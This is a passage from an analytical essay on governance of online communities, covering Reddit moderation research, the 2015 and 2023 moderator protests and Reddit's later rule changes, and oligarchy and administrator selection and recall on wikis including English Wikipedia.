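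Comparing people's comments before and after a removal would be misleading, because someone who posts an insult may be at their angriest then and would have calmed down whatever the moderators did. The researchers used the fact that moderators are often slow. About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment, and some people went on commenting in the meantime.

Suppose Ann and Ben each post an insult at noon, and moderators remove Ann's at 2:00 and Ben's at 3:00. Both also comment at 1:00 and 2:30. By 2:30 they have had equal time to calm down, but moderators have removed only Ann's insult. If Ann's conduct improves between the two comments and Ben's does not, the removal is the likely cause.

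Using pairs like this, the researchers found that removals reduced rule-breaking in the next comment. The effect appeared both in the same discussion (1,139 matched cases) and elsewhere in the subreddit (775). They found no evidence that a removal made people swear less, argue more persuasively or participate more in the community.

The method assumes that the delay before a removal is unrelated to how the person was behaving. If moderators reach the worst comments first, people whose comments were removed sooner would have been ruder from the start than those whose comments were removed later. The researchers found that the two groups broke rules at similar rates before the removal, which is reassuring. The result still covers only one later comment per person, and only people who were unusually active and who stayed. People who had a comment removed left r/ChangeMyView at somewhat higher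 rates than other members, and the researchers could not tell whether their leaving helped or hurt the forum.

These studies make it plausible that giving a reason helps people to comply. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from the reason rather than the removal, because moderators who give reasons may be better moderators in other ways. A randomised trial, like the one on r/science that tested a notice of the rules, could separate the two effects by having moderators explain only some removals. Moderators might reasonably object to deliberately withholding reasons from some users.

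### Political opponents and other like cases

The consistency test matters most when moderators and members disagree. Justin Huang and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in 2024 that moderators were more likely to remove comments with political leanings opposite to their own.

A difference in removal rates is not enough to show bias, because people who enter a forum full of their opponents may break more rules there. Suppose that the moderators of a left-leaning forum remove 5% of comments by left-wing users and 10% of comments by right-wing users. If exactly those shares broke a rule, the moderators treated everyone alike. If 10% of the comments on each side broke a rule, the moderators overlooked half of the offences on their own side. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to compare equally hostile comments from both sides, including the ones that moderators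 left up.

Bias can also enter before a moderator sees a comment. Much of what moderators review comes from members' reports, and members of a left-leaning forum may report right-wing insults more readily than left-wing ones. Even a moderator who judged every report impartially would then remove more comments from the right, and replacing the moderator would not correct the unequal treatment.

Some political removals pass all three tests. A subreddit for a candidate's supporters can publish a rule against campaigning for the other side, apply it to everyone and quote it in each removal notice. Someone who objects to these removals is objecting to the rule rather than to how moderators enforced it.

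Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, checked removed material against the rules. Their data covered July to October 2019 and came from 340 subreddits whose moderators had chosen to publish their logs. The logs contained 14,878 removals, 8,086 by human moderators and the rest by bots.

People create throwaway accounts for temporary use so that nobody can link a post to their main account. The researchers found that the odds of removal were about 72% higher for material from these accounts, after controlling for the kind of subreddit and the kind of post. As with the political comments, the reason is unclear. Moderators may distrust throwaway accounts, or the people who use them may break more rules.

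Guo and Caine took all 48 removed items from throwaway accounts and 48 removed items from ordinary accounts in the same subreddits. They checked each one against Reddit's policy and the subreddit's rules, and judged that all 96 had broken a rule. They also checked 96 items that moderators had left up and judged that none had broken a rule. They concluded that human moderators' removals were generally fair.

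The 96 reviewed items are too few to establish that conclusion, since they make up less than 1% of the removals. The review covered only 48 of the 14,830 removals from ordinary accounts. Even if those 48 had been a random sample, finding that every one had a basis in a rule would be compatible with as many as 6% of such removals, or about 900, having none. But the 48 came only from the 24 subreddits where moderators had removed something from a throwaway account, so they were not a random sample of the logs. Moderators who volunteer to publish their logs may also be more careful than most.

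The perfect score is a little surprising. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators often disagree with one another, so one would expect outside readers to disagree with them occasionally too. The researchers reviewed the removed items as a group, which suggests that they knew what the moderators had decided. Another reader might have left up "White people problems", one of the removed comments that they print.

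Taken at face value, the review is good evidence on the rule test but weak evidence on the consistency test, because a comment can break a rule that moderators enforce only against people they dislike. The 96 items that moderators left up offer some reassurance, since selective enforcement would leave rule-breaking comments from favoured members in place. But most comments on any forum break no rule, so a sample of that size could easily miss the ones that moderators chose to overlook.

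Other evidence on consistency comes from moderators themselves. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of them about how they work through the queue of reported posts. Nearly three quarters had at some point found a colleague handling the same report. Most of these said it happened rarely or occasionally, and often it only wasted time. Sometimes, though, one moderator removed a post while another was trying to approve it, and the team had to discuss who was right. In most cases only one moderator handles a report, so this kind of disagreement would go unnoticed. Of those surveyed, 58% said they consult colleagues while reviewing reports and 38% said they do not.

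Moderators also disagree about what makes two cases alike, including whether a person's conduct in other subreddits should count. One told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that when a comment might be a joke, they look for a history of trolling in other subreddits as well as their own. Another said that they "do not punish a person for behavior outside of the sub". Moderators interviewed by Atreja and colleagues looked at conduct elsewhere when they considered appeals. When the offence was a racist comment, one r/pics moderator held it against the person if they often commented in subreddits known for racism. In some cases moderators might ask a person banned for misinformation to stop taking part in conspiracy theory forums.

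Moderators can therefore treat two people who post the same words differently because of what they have said elsewhere. This is defensible when their history helps show what they meant, since the same remark can be sarcastic from one person and sincere from another. It is harder to defend when moderators hold the history itself against someone. Unless the subreddit's published rules mention conduct elsewhere, a decision on that ground fails the rule test, and the person had no way of knowing that their history would count.

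### The moderators' reply

Moderators can reasonably answer some of these complaints by saying that they are unpaid and have too much to do. Of the moderators in the 2025 survey, 43 spent one to five hours a week moderating, 23 spent six to ten, 20 spent eleven to twenty, and 14 spent more than twenty. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan had looked for people who posted in forums about moderation, so the sample probably overrepresents committed moderators. Some moderators reported an almost permanent backlog.

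One respondent wrote that their queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took them under ten minutes to clear. At 150 items, that is about four seconds each, which may be enough to spot obvious spam but not to read the conversation around a borderline remark, let alone write to its author. Most moderators do take longer over some cases, since more than 84% said they at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context.

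Appeals take longer still. A user can write one in a single line, but the moderator who answers it has to find the original comment, look through the user's history and often ask questions. Between April and December 2021, r/pics received 6,543 appeals, about 24 a day, and had eight moderators. Across Reddit, moderators imposed more than 4.9 million bans in 2021. Atreja and colleagues pointed out that if only 5% of the people affected appealed, moderators would have about 250,000 appeals to read.

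Many appeals are also abusive. A program that scores text for rudeness classified about 13% of the appeals in the r/pics study as toxic. The program makes mistakes, for instance when a user quotes their own insult to apologise for it, but the moderators described plenty of real abuse. They mute abusive users to stop further messages, but by then they have already read the abuse.

Volunteer moderators' limited time goes a long way towards excusing those who give no reason or a very short one. It is a weaker excuse for treating similar cases differently, although tired people in a hurry will do so more often. It also explains why few teams would welcome independent appeals. On English-language Wikipedia, such an appeal takes the time of a second, uninvolved administrator. On Reddit, somebody would have to find a second volunteer who knew the subreddit well enough to judge.

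### An experiment with appeals

Atreja and colleagues tried to reduce moderators' work on appeals while leaving the decisions to them. With the r/pics team they built AppealMod, a bot that answers each appeal with a link to a form and hides the appeal from moderators until the user completes the form. On the form, users give the stated reason for their ban, put the rule in their own words, explain what led them to break it and say what they would do differently. They then choose which of five sample comments r/pics should allow. The bot passes the appeal and the answers to the moderators for a decision. Half of the users who completed the form took less than five minutes.

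Between April and August 2022 the researchers randomly assigned people who appealed either to the usual process or to AppealMod.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |

With AppealMod's form, moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read and granted almost as many. The success rate was 11.0% under the usual process and 9.5% with AppealMod, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a true drop of as much as five percentage points, which would be nearly half of all successful appeals.

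The table also shows that even under the usual process, moderators left 175 of 438 appeals unanswered, so two in five people received no reason for the refusal. With AppealMod, 80% of people who completed the form got a reply, compared with 60% under the usual process. But most people did not complete it, and only 24% of everyone who appealed through AppealMod heard from a human.

The researchers argue that people who gave up on the form mostly had weak cases. They trained a program on earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal, and found that people it rated more likely to succeed were also more likely to finish the form. This shows that the form kept the appeals moderators tend to favour, but not that those appeals deserved to succeed, because the program's predictions were based on the moderators' own past decisions. If moderators had wrongly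 refused some kind of appeal for years, the program would rate those appeals as weak. The researchers also acknowledge that the form may have deterred people who struggle to write in English.

Another problem is that the form is written as if the user did break a rule. The moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to reinstate people who apologised, and less likely to reinstate those who denied a mistake or blamed the moderators. This makes sense if an appeal is a request for a second chance, because someone who understands the rule is less likely to break it again. But someone who did nothing wrong must either apologise for an offence they did not commit or argue with the people who banned them and look unrepentant. The moderators accepted that they sometimes ban people wrongly, and one said that a colleague who "simply did not get the joke" might have banned someone. A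 reviewer from outside the team would have less reason to take a denial personally.

The researchers did not tell users about the experiment because both they and the moderators thought people would behave differently if they knew. Instead, the researchers obtained the moderators' consent and treated it as consent on the users' behalf, because they considered moderators to be representatives of the community. However, members of r/pics had not elected the moderators, and the users in the experiment were in a dispute with them at the time.

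None of the people the moderators reinstated were banned again during the experiment. The moderators may have been good at recognising who would behave, or they may have been so strict that they turned away many people who would have behaved just as well. To find out which, they would have had to reinstate some people they wanted to refuse.

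## Reddit's moderators against the company that hosts them

### Who can remove a moderator

Members who think a moderator bans people unfairly cannot remove that moderator. Only Reddit staff and more senior moderators can, as Matias (2016) explains in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*. Seniority depends on the order of appointment. Suppose Olga founds a subreddit and appoints Sam in 2015 and Priya in 2020. Olga can remove both, Sam can remove Priya if his permissions allow it, and Priya cannot remove anyone. If Olga starts to abuse her position, Sam and Priya can argue with her or resign, but they cannot remove her even if every member agrees with them.

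Reddit's software had no ballot feature when Matias studied it, so subreddits that wanted elections had to build their own voting systems. Even in those elections, the existing moderators sometimes decided who could stand. A moderator of a subreddit for a minority group told Matias that they screened candidates because bigots might otherwise win.

The seniority order prevents a new moderator from seizing a subreddit from its founder, but it can also protect a corrupt team. In 2015 a games company offered some moderators early access to a Star Wars game in exchange for removing leaked material. One moderator reported this to Reddit, and the others removed that moderator from the team. The others kept control until Reddit banned them for taking a bribe.

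Members can sometimes bring about a change of moderators by creating a scandal. In 2014 users accused the moderators of a large technology subreddit of censoring political discussions, and one user charted a sharp drop in posts about surveillance. The international press covered the story, Reddit penalised the subreddit, and the remaining moderators announced that those responsible had left. An election might have achieved the same result without press coverage or the company's intervention.

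### The 2015 blackout

The company has its own interests, and moderators have twice organised against it on a large scale. The first time was in July 2015, after Reddit dismissed an employee who helped moderators run live question-and-answer sessions with well-known people. The moderators of r/IamA, which hosted these sessions, were in the middle of one, and they closed the subreddit while they decided what to do. Other teams had been asking the company for better software and more coordination, and many of them closed their subreddits too.

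Moderators closed 2,278 subreddits. Millions of people lost access to parts of the site, and Reddit lost advertising revenue. According to Matias, the company conceded within hours. Its chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week later, and within two months Reddit had hired its first chief technical officer, partly to improve the moderation software. Matias considers the blackout a success, but it is hard to say how much of this the blackout caused, because Reddit was already under pressure from racist and bullying groups it had recently banned.

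Matias also examined why some subreddits joined and most did not. In a post for the Social Media Collective (2016), he described a statistical comparison of 52,735 active subreddits, based on explanations he had developed with Reddit users in public discussions. Subreddits were more likely to join if they had more moderators, if the moderators' work was heavier or riskier, or if their moderators took part in forums about Reddit itself. They were less likely to join if their moderators were more active in their own subreddit.

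This suggests that the blackout spread more through ties among moderators than through their attachment to their own communities. But the evidence is a correlation, and moderators who spent more time with their members may have disliked the company's conduct just as much while being more reluctant to lock those members out.

Many teams asked members what to do, and some were pushed into the protest by private messages and votes.

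Other moderators ignored their members' votes. In one network of subreddits that shared moderators and policies, one subreddit voted to join the protest. The network's central moderators called the vote the work of a "rogue faction" and kept every forum open. Another moderator admitted that the vote was a way to keep protesters busy while the team decided. Moderators also doubted the results because people from elsewhere on Reddit could vote. When the subreddits reopened, some members who had missed the votes were angry, and some teams expelled a moderator who had acted without consulting anyone.

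Matias used these disputes to argue that moderators answer to the platform, their members and other moderators all at once. Earlier researchers had usually concentrated on one of these relationships, describing moderators as unpaid workers for a company, citizens serving a community, or a small oligarchy that keeps power for itself. Matias called the work "civic labor" because a moderator has to satisfy all three groups. He drew on interviews with 14 moderators and hundreds of public statements and discussions, but moderators of subreddits allegedly associated with hate speech refused to talk to him.

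The three parties do not have equal power over a moderator, because members can only complain, refuse to cooperate or leave. A moderator may therefore have to answer to members by explaining a decision, but members cannot dismiss the moderator for it.

### The 2023 protest

On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software reads and posts to the site. The chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the main reason was that companies had been training LLMs on Reddit comments for free. But the charge, $0.24 per 1,000 requests, also applied to independent phone apps for reading Reddit. One of these apps, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users and could not afford it. Moderators also objected because many of them relied on outside tools to remove spam and hateful posts.

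As in 2015, moderators coordinated across subreddits, and some consulted their members. In *Community Autonomy and Centralised Governance*, a study of 139 posts about the protest, Du Plessis found that r/AskReddit and r/webdev held votes on whether to close. Some users thought the plan was too timid, and one wrote that going dark for two days "isn't a protest, it's taking a break".

The closures began on Monday 12 June. By 10:15 that morning in New York, nearly 7,200 subreddits had closed, according to Morris's *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (2023). Later that week Fortune (2023) put the number at nearly 9,000, and du Plessis gives a peak of more than 9,000. About four times as many subreddits closed as in 2015, but Reddit did not withdraw the charges.

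Tweakers' *Reddit-ceo wil 'democratisch systeem' voor wegstemmen moderators* reported later in June that about 80% of the 5,000 largest subreddits had reopened, and that internal memos suggested the protest had barely affected revenue. Reddit staff then gave moderators of the subreddits still closed deadlines to explain how they would reopen, according to The Verge, a technology news site. One of the largest of these subreddits received a message saying that its closure to its members "cannot continue". A user whom du Plessis quotes said that Reddit had threatened to replace entire moderator teams.

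Some moderators reopened their forums but made them less useful to the company. They allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver, restricted a video forum to text, or labelled a subreddit "not safe for work", which reduced its advertising revenue. Three former moderators of r/malefashionadvice told The Verge that Reddit had carried out its threat and removed them, and the list of moderators then contained only a company account. The community's Discord server grew from 2,000 to 5,000 users in about a week, so some members evidently followed the old team or at least wanted somewhere else to talk.

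Apollo and other apps closed on 1 July. Reddit made exceptions for some accessibility apps and moderation tools but kept its prices. The moderators may have done worse than in 2015 because they were asking for more. Better software and more notice cost Reddit relatively little, whereas the API charges were part of its plan to make money from its data. Reddit also benefited because many subreddits had announced in advance that they would close for only two days.

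Reddit could probably replace moderators' labour more easily than it could do without their forums. WNYC Studios' *The Battle to Save Reddit* cites a 2020 Northwestern study that valued the work of about 21,000 active moderators at $3.4 million a year or more. This is a small sum for a company with tens of millions of daily users, although it leaves out the value of what moderators know about their communities. Closing a subreddit gave moderators more leverage than withholding their labour, because people could no longer read years of discussions that they came to Reddit for.

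### Whether members backed the moderators

Huffman argued that the protest had at first reflected a general feeling among users, but that those still taking part represented them less and less. He told NBC News that members should be able to vote moderators out, as voters can with politicians and shareholders can with businesspeople. He was right that the existing system was weak. It is unclear whether he had figures for how members felt about this protest, and the available studies did not measure support among a representative group of members.

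Du Plessis chose posts about the protest from nine subreddits, so their writers were probably unusually interested in it. The votes are better evidence of what particular communities wanted, but turnout and interference from outsiders are again problems. A subreddit with millions of members may have had only a few thousand voters, and the casual readers who lost most from a closure were probably the least likely to notice the poll.

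In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) identified 9,125 accounts that had posted in the subreddits for six independent apps, assumed that their owners used those apps, and followed their comments from January to November 2023. The average number of these accounts active each day was 22% lower from August to November than from February to May. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so.

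The researchers say 22% of the app users left permanently. The fall in daily activity is weaker evidence of departures, since it could include people who stayed but commented less often. But 331 accounts made their last comment on 30 June, the day before the apps closed, compared with a daily average of about six over the previous six months. That spike would be hard to explain without the closures.

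Waltenberger and colleagues found no discernible effect on Reddit as a whole, which they checked by counting all users' comments in ten large subreddits popular with the app users. They inferred that moderators' "incitation" had probably contributed more to users' discontent than the changes themselves. Their data do not establish this, because someone might have supported the protest but stayed on Reddit because no other site was comparable. The researchers thought switching apps was much easier than switching sites. Comment counts cannot distinguish such a person from someone who never cared about the charges.

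The API charges also made the question harder to study. *Reddit blackout announcements*, a dataset of pinned posts from 5,351 subreddits on 11 and 12 June 2023, reports that researchers can no longer collect such material this way without outside funding.

### Staff approval for closures

On 30 September 2024 Reddit took away moderators' power to close a subreddit at will. Moderators now have to ask staff before changing a forum between public, restricted and private, or changing its "not safe for work" label. Only approved members can read a private subreddit, while anyone can read a restricted one but only approved members can post.

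Knobloch reports in *Reaction to protests* that Reddit reviews requests within 24 hours and automatically approves those from subreddits that have fewer than 5,000 members or are less than 30 days old. Moderators can also restrict a subreddit for up to seven days without permission. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* (2024) likewise reports that temporary restrictions don't need permission.

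Reddit's vice president of community, Laura Nestler, presented the change as a way to protect the platform. Moderators objected, and Information Age wrote that the new staff powers would seriously hinder users' main method of protest. In *Reddit's Anti-Protest Policy Exposed*, Westenberg called the policy a "scorched earth response" to the events of 2023.

Because temporary restriction is exempt, moderators can still stop new posts immediately if outsiders flood a forum with abuse. They could also use it to stage a two-day protest, but this would put much less pressure on Reddit than their old power did, because readers could still find old discussions and Reddit could still show them advertisements.

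Moderators can still act together without the power to close a forum. In January 2025, dozens of subreddits banned links to Elon Musk's social network, X, after he made a gesture at a presidential inauguration event that many people took for a Nazi salute. Engadget's *Dozens of subreddits are banning X links from their communities* reported that several others were polling their members about a ban. But Reddit had much less reason to interfere, because the target was another company.

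### The cap on large communities

Reddit next limited how many large communities one person could moderate. In September 2025 it announced a maximum of five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors each. The company said the change would affect fewer than 0.1% of active moderators. It phased the limit in over six months, with enforcement due to begin in late March 2026. *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* reports that some of those affected could become advisers from January 2026.

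Reddit justified its new moderator cap by saying that distinct communities need distinct leaders. This is reasonable, since someone who runs twenty huge forums can hardly know them all well. But a moderator who runs several large forums may be good at it, and the members of a forum that loses one have no more say in the removal than they had in the appointment. Reddit had tried a narrower cap on its most popular subreddits more than a decade earlier, which Rhodes, in *Can Reddit's new moderator cap fix the site's power struggle?*, said went largely unannounced.

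The cap may also make protests harder to organise, because people who moderate several large subreddits can carry plans between them, much as they carry some kinds of rules. This effect is uncertain, because shared moderators can also hold a protest back. In 2015 Matias saw networks of closely allied subreddits stay out of the blackout together. Du Plessis quotes a user who thought the "supermods" had discovered in 2023 that they had little influence over the company or ordinary users.

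### A check on moderators, or the loss of a counterweight

One way to understand these events is that the company checks entrenched moderators whom nobody else can remove. The bribery case supports this, since the honest moderator had lost to the rest of the team until Reddit stepped in. So does the Emeryville case, where the founder had run the subreddit since 2011 and called his replacement a "hostile takeover", according to The E'ville Eye. The cap is also consistent with this interpretation, because it applies to people with power over many large forums whether or not they have protested.

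But Reddit still has not given members the power to vote moderators out, which Huffman said they should have. This would have been the obvious reform if the main aim had been accountability to members, and Reddit controls the software needed to make it. Reddit left moderators less powerful in relation to the company and hardly more answerable to their communities.

On the rival interpretation, Reddit has weakened the only organised group able to resist it. The best evidence is the rule on closures, which took away moderators' power to close subreddits after they had used it in a protest. The exceptions for small and new subreddits also fit, since closing those does the company little harm. Users who act alone have much less influence. Waltenberger and colleagues found that even a wave of departures among app users made no visible difference to the site, so leaving was a weak threat unless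 moderators could organise a collective complaint.

Moderators can still put pressure on Reddit by resigning together, restricting their forums for a week or embarrassing the company in the press. They also still run subreddits from day to day. In KBIA's *Matt Fetterly* (2026), a moderator of the subreddit for Columbia, Missouri, said that staff have the final say on everything but allow moderators "a wide latitude". He is only one moderator, and a city forum gives the company few reasons to intervene, but the thousands of different sets of rules on the site are consistent with his account. Reddit now also supplies more of the moderation tools, such as Rules Hub, which Android Authority says the company tested in over 700 communities. Moderators who adopt these tools will depend on Reddit for more of their work.

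The two interpretations are compatible because they apply best to different disputes. When members quarreled with a moderator, as in Emeryville, Reddit had little at stake and could act as a fairly neutral outsider. In 2023 Reddit was a party to the quarrel and also decided the outcome, so Madison's objection to anyone judging his own cause applies to Reddit too.

*The Federalists of the Internet?* compares Reddit's layers of moderation to a federal system. The comparison is useful for describing how everyday work is divided, but in a federation the states have powers that the national government cannot simply withdraw. For years, Reddit's moderators had the power to close their forums, but the company removed it with an announcement. The Wikimedia Foundation can also overrule volunteers, although, unlike Reddit, it does not sell advertising on their work.

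Reddit could have stopped moderators from closing a forum against their members' wishes with a narrower rule that allowed any closure members supported in a properly run vote. It has the account data to exclude from such a vote the outsiders whom moderators worried about in 2015. None of the reported exceptions to the actual rule covers a closure that members have voted for, so it restrains a community acting together as well as a moderator acting alone.

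## How wiki administrators gain, keep and lose power

On many wikis, members help to choose the officeholders who govern them, which Reddit users usually cannot do. The best-known theory of how such organisations develop predicts that a few people will still end up with most of the power. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why this happened so often in parties that believed in democracy. He argued that a membership organisation becomes more complex as it grows, and that a small group of practised leaders then takes control of its decisions. These leaders develop an interest in preserving the organisation and their own positions, and they pursue it even when it conflicts with what the members want. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

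The law combines two claims. The first, entrenchment, is that early or senior officeholders keep their power as the community grows, whether or not they abuse it. The second is that these officeholders come to want different things from everyone else. A wiki could fit the first claim without fitting the second.

### The iron law on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested both claims on wikis hosted by Wikia, a company founded in 2004. The wikis covered subjects such as video games, television series and the city of Seattle. Most of the 76,473 wikis were tiny, so the researchers kept only the 1% with the most contributors. After dropping those with corrupted data, they had 683 wikis, with a median of 218 contributors and seven administrators. Their data included every edit up to April 2010.

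They predicted that as a wiki gained contributors:

- it would become less likely to appoint new administrators
- administrators would do more of the editing on "project" pages, where members discuss rules and policies
- administrators would undo more edits by experienced contributors

They used the prediction about undone edits to test whether leaders and members want different things. To exclude vandals, they counted people as experienced only if at least five of their edits had survived and no more than a quarter had been undone.

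All three predictions held. For each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of contributors, which means growth by a factor of about 2.72, Shaw and Hill found that the odds of appointing an administrator in a given week were 0.81 times as high. Tenfold growth is 2.30 log-units, so it corresponds to odds about 0.62 times as high (0.81 to the power of 2.30).

Wikis in the sample appointed an administrator in about 2% of weeks, or odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying these odds by 0.62 gives a probability of about 1.25%, so a wiki that had appointed an administrator about once every 50 weeks would do so about once every 80.

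This comparison holds everything else in the model constant, including how many people edited that week and how many edits they made. But the number of contributors includes everyone who had ever edited the wiki, even those who left years earlier. The figure of 0.62 therefore compares two equally busy wikis, one of which has had ten times as many contributors over its lifetime. That wiki unsurprisingly does not need many more administrators.

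Wikis usually get busier as they grow, and the same model links busier weeks with higher odds of an appointment. If contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all grew tenfold while the number of administrators stayed the same, the published coefficients imply that the odds would be about 1.4 times as high. The wiki would make slightly more appointments, but power would still become more concentrated because there would be ten times as many contributors.

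The other two results are much smaller than the paper's text suggests. Shaw and Hill wrote that 1% growth in contributor accounts was associated with 3% more administrative editing by administrators and 5% more undone edits by experienced contributors. At those rates, a wiki that doubled in size would have about eight times as much administrative editing and about thirty times as many undone edits. But the coefficients in their table are 0.025 and 0.045, so 1% growth in accounts goes with increases of only 0.025% and 0.045%. Increases of roughly 3% and 5% go with growth by a factor of 2.72, and even tenfold growth goes with increases of only about 6% and 11%.

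Shaw and Hill acknowledged that for a typical wiki the last two effects came to fractions of an edit per week. But they argued that having even one edit undone can discourage a contributor, and that Michels never said how much oligarchy his law required. Their results are therefore better evidence that wikis move toward oligarchy, as the law predicts, than that the effect is strong.

### Concentration and abuse

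Each time an administrator removed an experienced member's contribution, Shaw and Hill took it as a sign that administrators and members wanted different things. But people who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it. Suppose an experienced member of a wiki about a television series adds a rumour about the ending, and an administrator removes it because the wiki requires a source. In Shaw and Hill's data, this looks the same as an administrator removing a well-sourced theory out of dislike for its author.

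The increase in administrative editing could also mean either that administrators shut other people out of the discussion of rules or that other people are glad to leave it to them. As a wiki gained contributors, fewer people took part for the same amount of activity on the project pages, which fits both explanations. To find abuse, someone would have to read the disputes and check whether administrators applied the rules to their friends as they did to others.

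The three tests also did not follow individual administrators to see whether the same people stayed in charge. Shaw and Hill illustrated the pattern with Seattle Wiki, which is a clear case of entrenchment because it appointed no administrators after late 2005, although its number of contributors kept growing until 2010. But its administrators were undoing experienced contributors' work less often than before, so the wiki is a poor example of leaders turning against members.

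*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) cites Shaw and Hill for the claim that most such projects become oligarchic over time. But Shaw and Hill estimated averages across 683 wikis and did not count how many had become oligarchies. They noted that some wikis were more robustly democratic than others, but considered these exceptional.

Later studies mostly tested related claims. In *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) used hundreds of Wikia wikis to replicate research on English Wikipedia. They confirmed that norms tend to become harder to change and that quality control may put newcomers off. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) mapped the links between Wikipedia's pages about its norms and found something similar. The most influential pages were also the earliest, and newer ones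 did not gain influence fast enough to displace them. Early members can therefore keep some influence through the rules they wrote, even after giving up office. But many of these pages cover technical matters, such as how to name an article, where an old convention may survive simply because it works.

*Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (Yun, 2016) analysed the histories of more than 267 million items across the Wikimedia projects and found that a few people came to dominate editing early on. Yun called this an oligarchy, but writing a large share of an encyclopedia does not necessarily give someone power over the other writers.

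Two studies give less support to Michels's iron law of oligarchy. In a 2009 article, Konieczny described how English Wikipedia made decisions and concluded that many factors prevented or slowed oligarchy there. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) examined the written rules of projects in the Apache Software Foundation, which supports volunteer-built software. More of the rules applied to ordinary participants than to administrators, but the rules for participants were no more restrictive. The Apache study is only modest evidence against the iron law, because even-handed rules can be enforced unevenly.

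### Choosing administrators on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia is a useful test of whether formal checks can restrain officeholders, because it has several such checks and they leave public records. Until 2024, editors could become administrators only by winning other editors' support in a week-long public discussion called a request for adminship. Volunteers known as bureaucrats judge whether the support is wide enough.

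In October 2024 editors tried an alternative, the administrator election, in which they discuss the candidates for three days and then vote by secret ballot. Eleven of the 32 candidates succeeded, according to Wikipedia's October 2024 administrator elections page. In early 2025 editors made elections permanent, with one every five months. Candidates can now choose either route.

| Procedure | How editors decide | Threshold |
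|---|---|---|
| Request for adminship | Public discussion and declared votes | Normally passes above 75%; bureaucrats decide between 65% and 75% |
| Administrator election | Secret ballot | 70% |
| Recall petition | Public signatures | 25 signatures within 30 days force a new vote |
| New request after a recall | Public discussion and declared votes | Passes at 60%; bureaucrats decide between 50% and 60% |

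Wikipedia's page on administrators lists only one formal requirement for candidates, "extended-confirmed" status, which an account receives automatically after 30 days and 500 edits. The unwritten requirements are much harder to meet. For *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 805 administrators of six language editions and interviewed 12 current or former ones. Just over half of those surveyed had found the unofficial requirements somewhat or very difficult. Interviewees said that on English Wikipedia a candidate needs an existing administrator as a sponsor, and that voters may hold a self-nomination against a candidate. A former administrator said there was "no consistent standard".

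A system in which officeholders sponsor their successors could easily produce the closed group that Michels described, and research on the votes gives some support to this worry. Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg found in *Governance in Social Media* (2010) that an editor's chance of supporting a candidate depended strongly on how the two compared, not only on the candidate's merits. In a public vote, editors can also see who has already voted and how. This may inform them about a candidate they barely know, but it may also lead them to follow well-known editors. A secret ballot reduces that pressure, though it also lets editors vote against a candidate without giving a reason the candidate could answer.

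About half of English Wikipedia's requests for adminship succeeded over the decade from 2013, compared with 28% on the Spanish edition and 71% on the French. In English Wikipedia's 2024 election, a new route to adminship, about a third of candidates succeeded. The lower rate does not show that elections are harsher, because they may have attracted people who would not have risked a public request.

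### A shortage of successors

English Wikipedia promoted just over 400 administrators in 2007 and about ten in 2018. It had 838 administrators in October 2024, and fewer than half of them used their tools in a typical month. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues, who work for the Wikimedia Foundation, examined activity in 284 language editions between 2018 and 2025. About half of the editions gained active administrators, but 14 of the 21 editions with the largest numbers of active administrators lost some, and English Wikipedia lost the most.

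The decline came mainly from a lack of recruits. Administrators left at a steady rate, but in ten of the 14 shrinking editions too few people replaced them. About three quarters of the administrators surveyed expected to still be in office two years later.

A shrinking group of long-serving people holds the power and few newcomers join it, which from outside resembles an oligarchy. But the survey of potential administrators suggests that most were not trying to become administrators. Of those on English Wikipedia, 63% had little or no interest in the job. Across the six editions, people who were not interested most often said they preferred editing (66%) or that the work took too much time (55%). Some (35%) feared conflict, with good reason, since 69% of current administrators reported abuse or harassment.

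Few respondents blamed the selection process, which is the usual explanation on Wikipedia itself. Wikipedia's 2024 review of requests for adminship states that the community widely agrees that the process is toxic and discourages qualified people, and attempts to reform it in 2015 and 2021 had changed little. One former administrator described their request as "the worst week of my life". Both accounts may be right, since most editors never consider making a request, and the process may put off many of the few who do.

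If so, elections will help less than their supporters hope, although even a few extra recruits matter when there are so few. The review also introduced volunteer monitors to enforce civility during requests.

The shortage matters for the iron law because it offers a less sinister explanation for one of Shaw and Hill's findings. A wiki may stop appointing administrators because the existing ones guard their position or because nobody else wants the work. Either way, members have fewer people to choose between and more reason to tolerate a bad administrator.

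### Recall

Until 2024, Wikipedia editors could choose administrators but not dismiss them. According to The Signpost (2024), a newspaper the editors write, only the Arbitration Committee could remove an administrator's tools without the administrator's cooperation. Some administrators had promised to resign if enough people asked, but nobody could enforce those promises. Editors failed to agree on a binding procedure in 2006 and 2019, then adopted one on 26 October 2024.

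Under the new procedure, an editor starts a petition against an administrator. If 25 extended-confirmed editors sign it within 30 days, the administrator must make a new request for adminship or stand in an administrator election. Wikipedia's administrator recall policy allows bureaucrats to remove the administrator's tools if the administrator loses the vote or delays it too long. A recall does not affect certain more sensitive permissions, such as the right to see the network addresses behind accounts.

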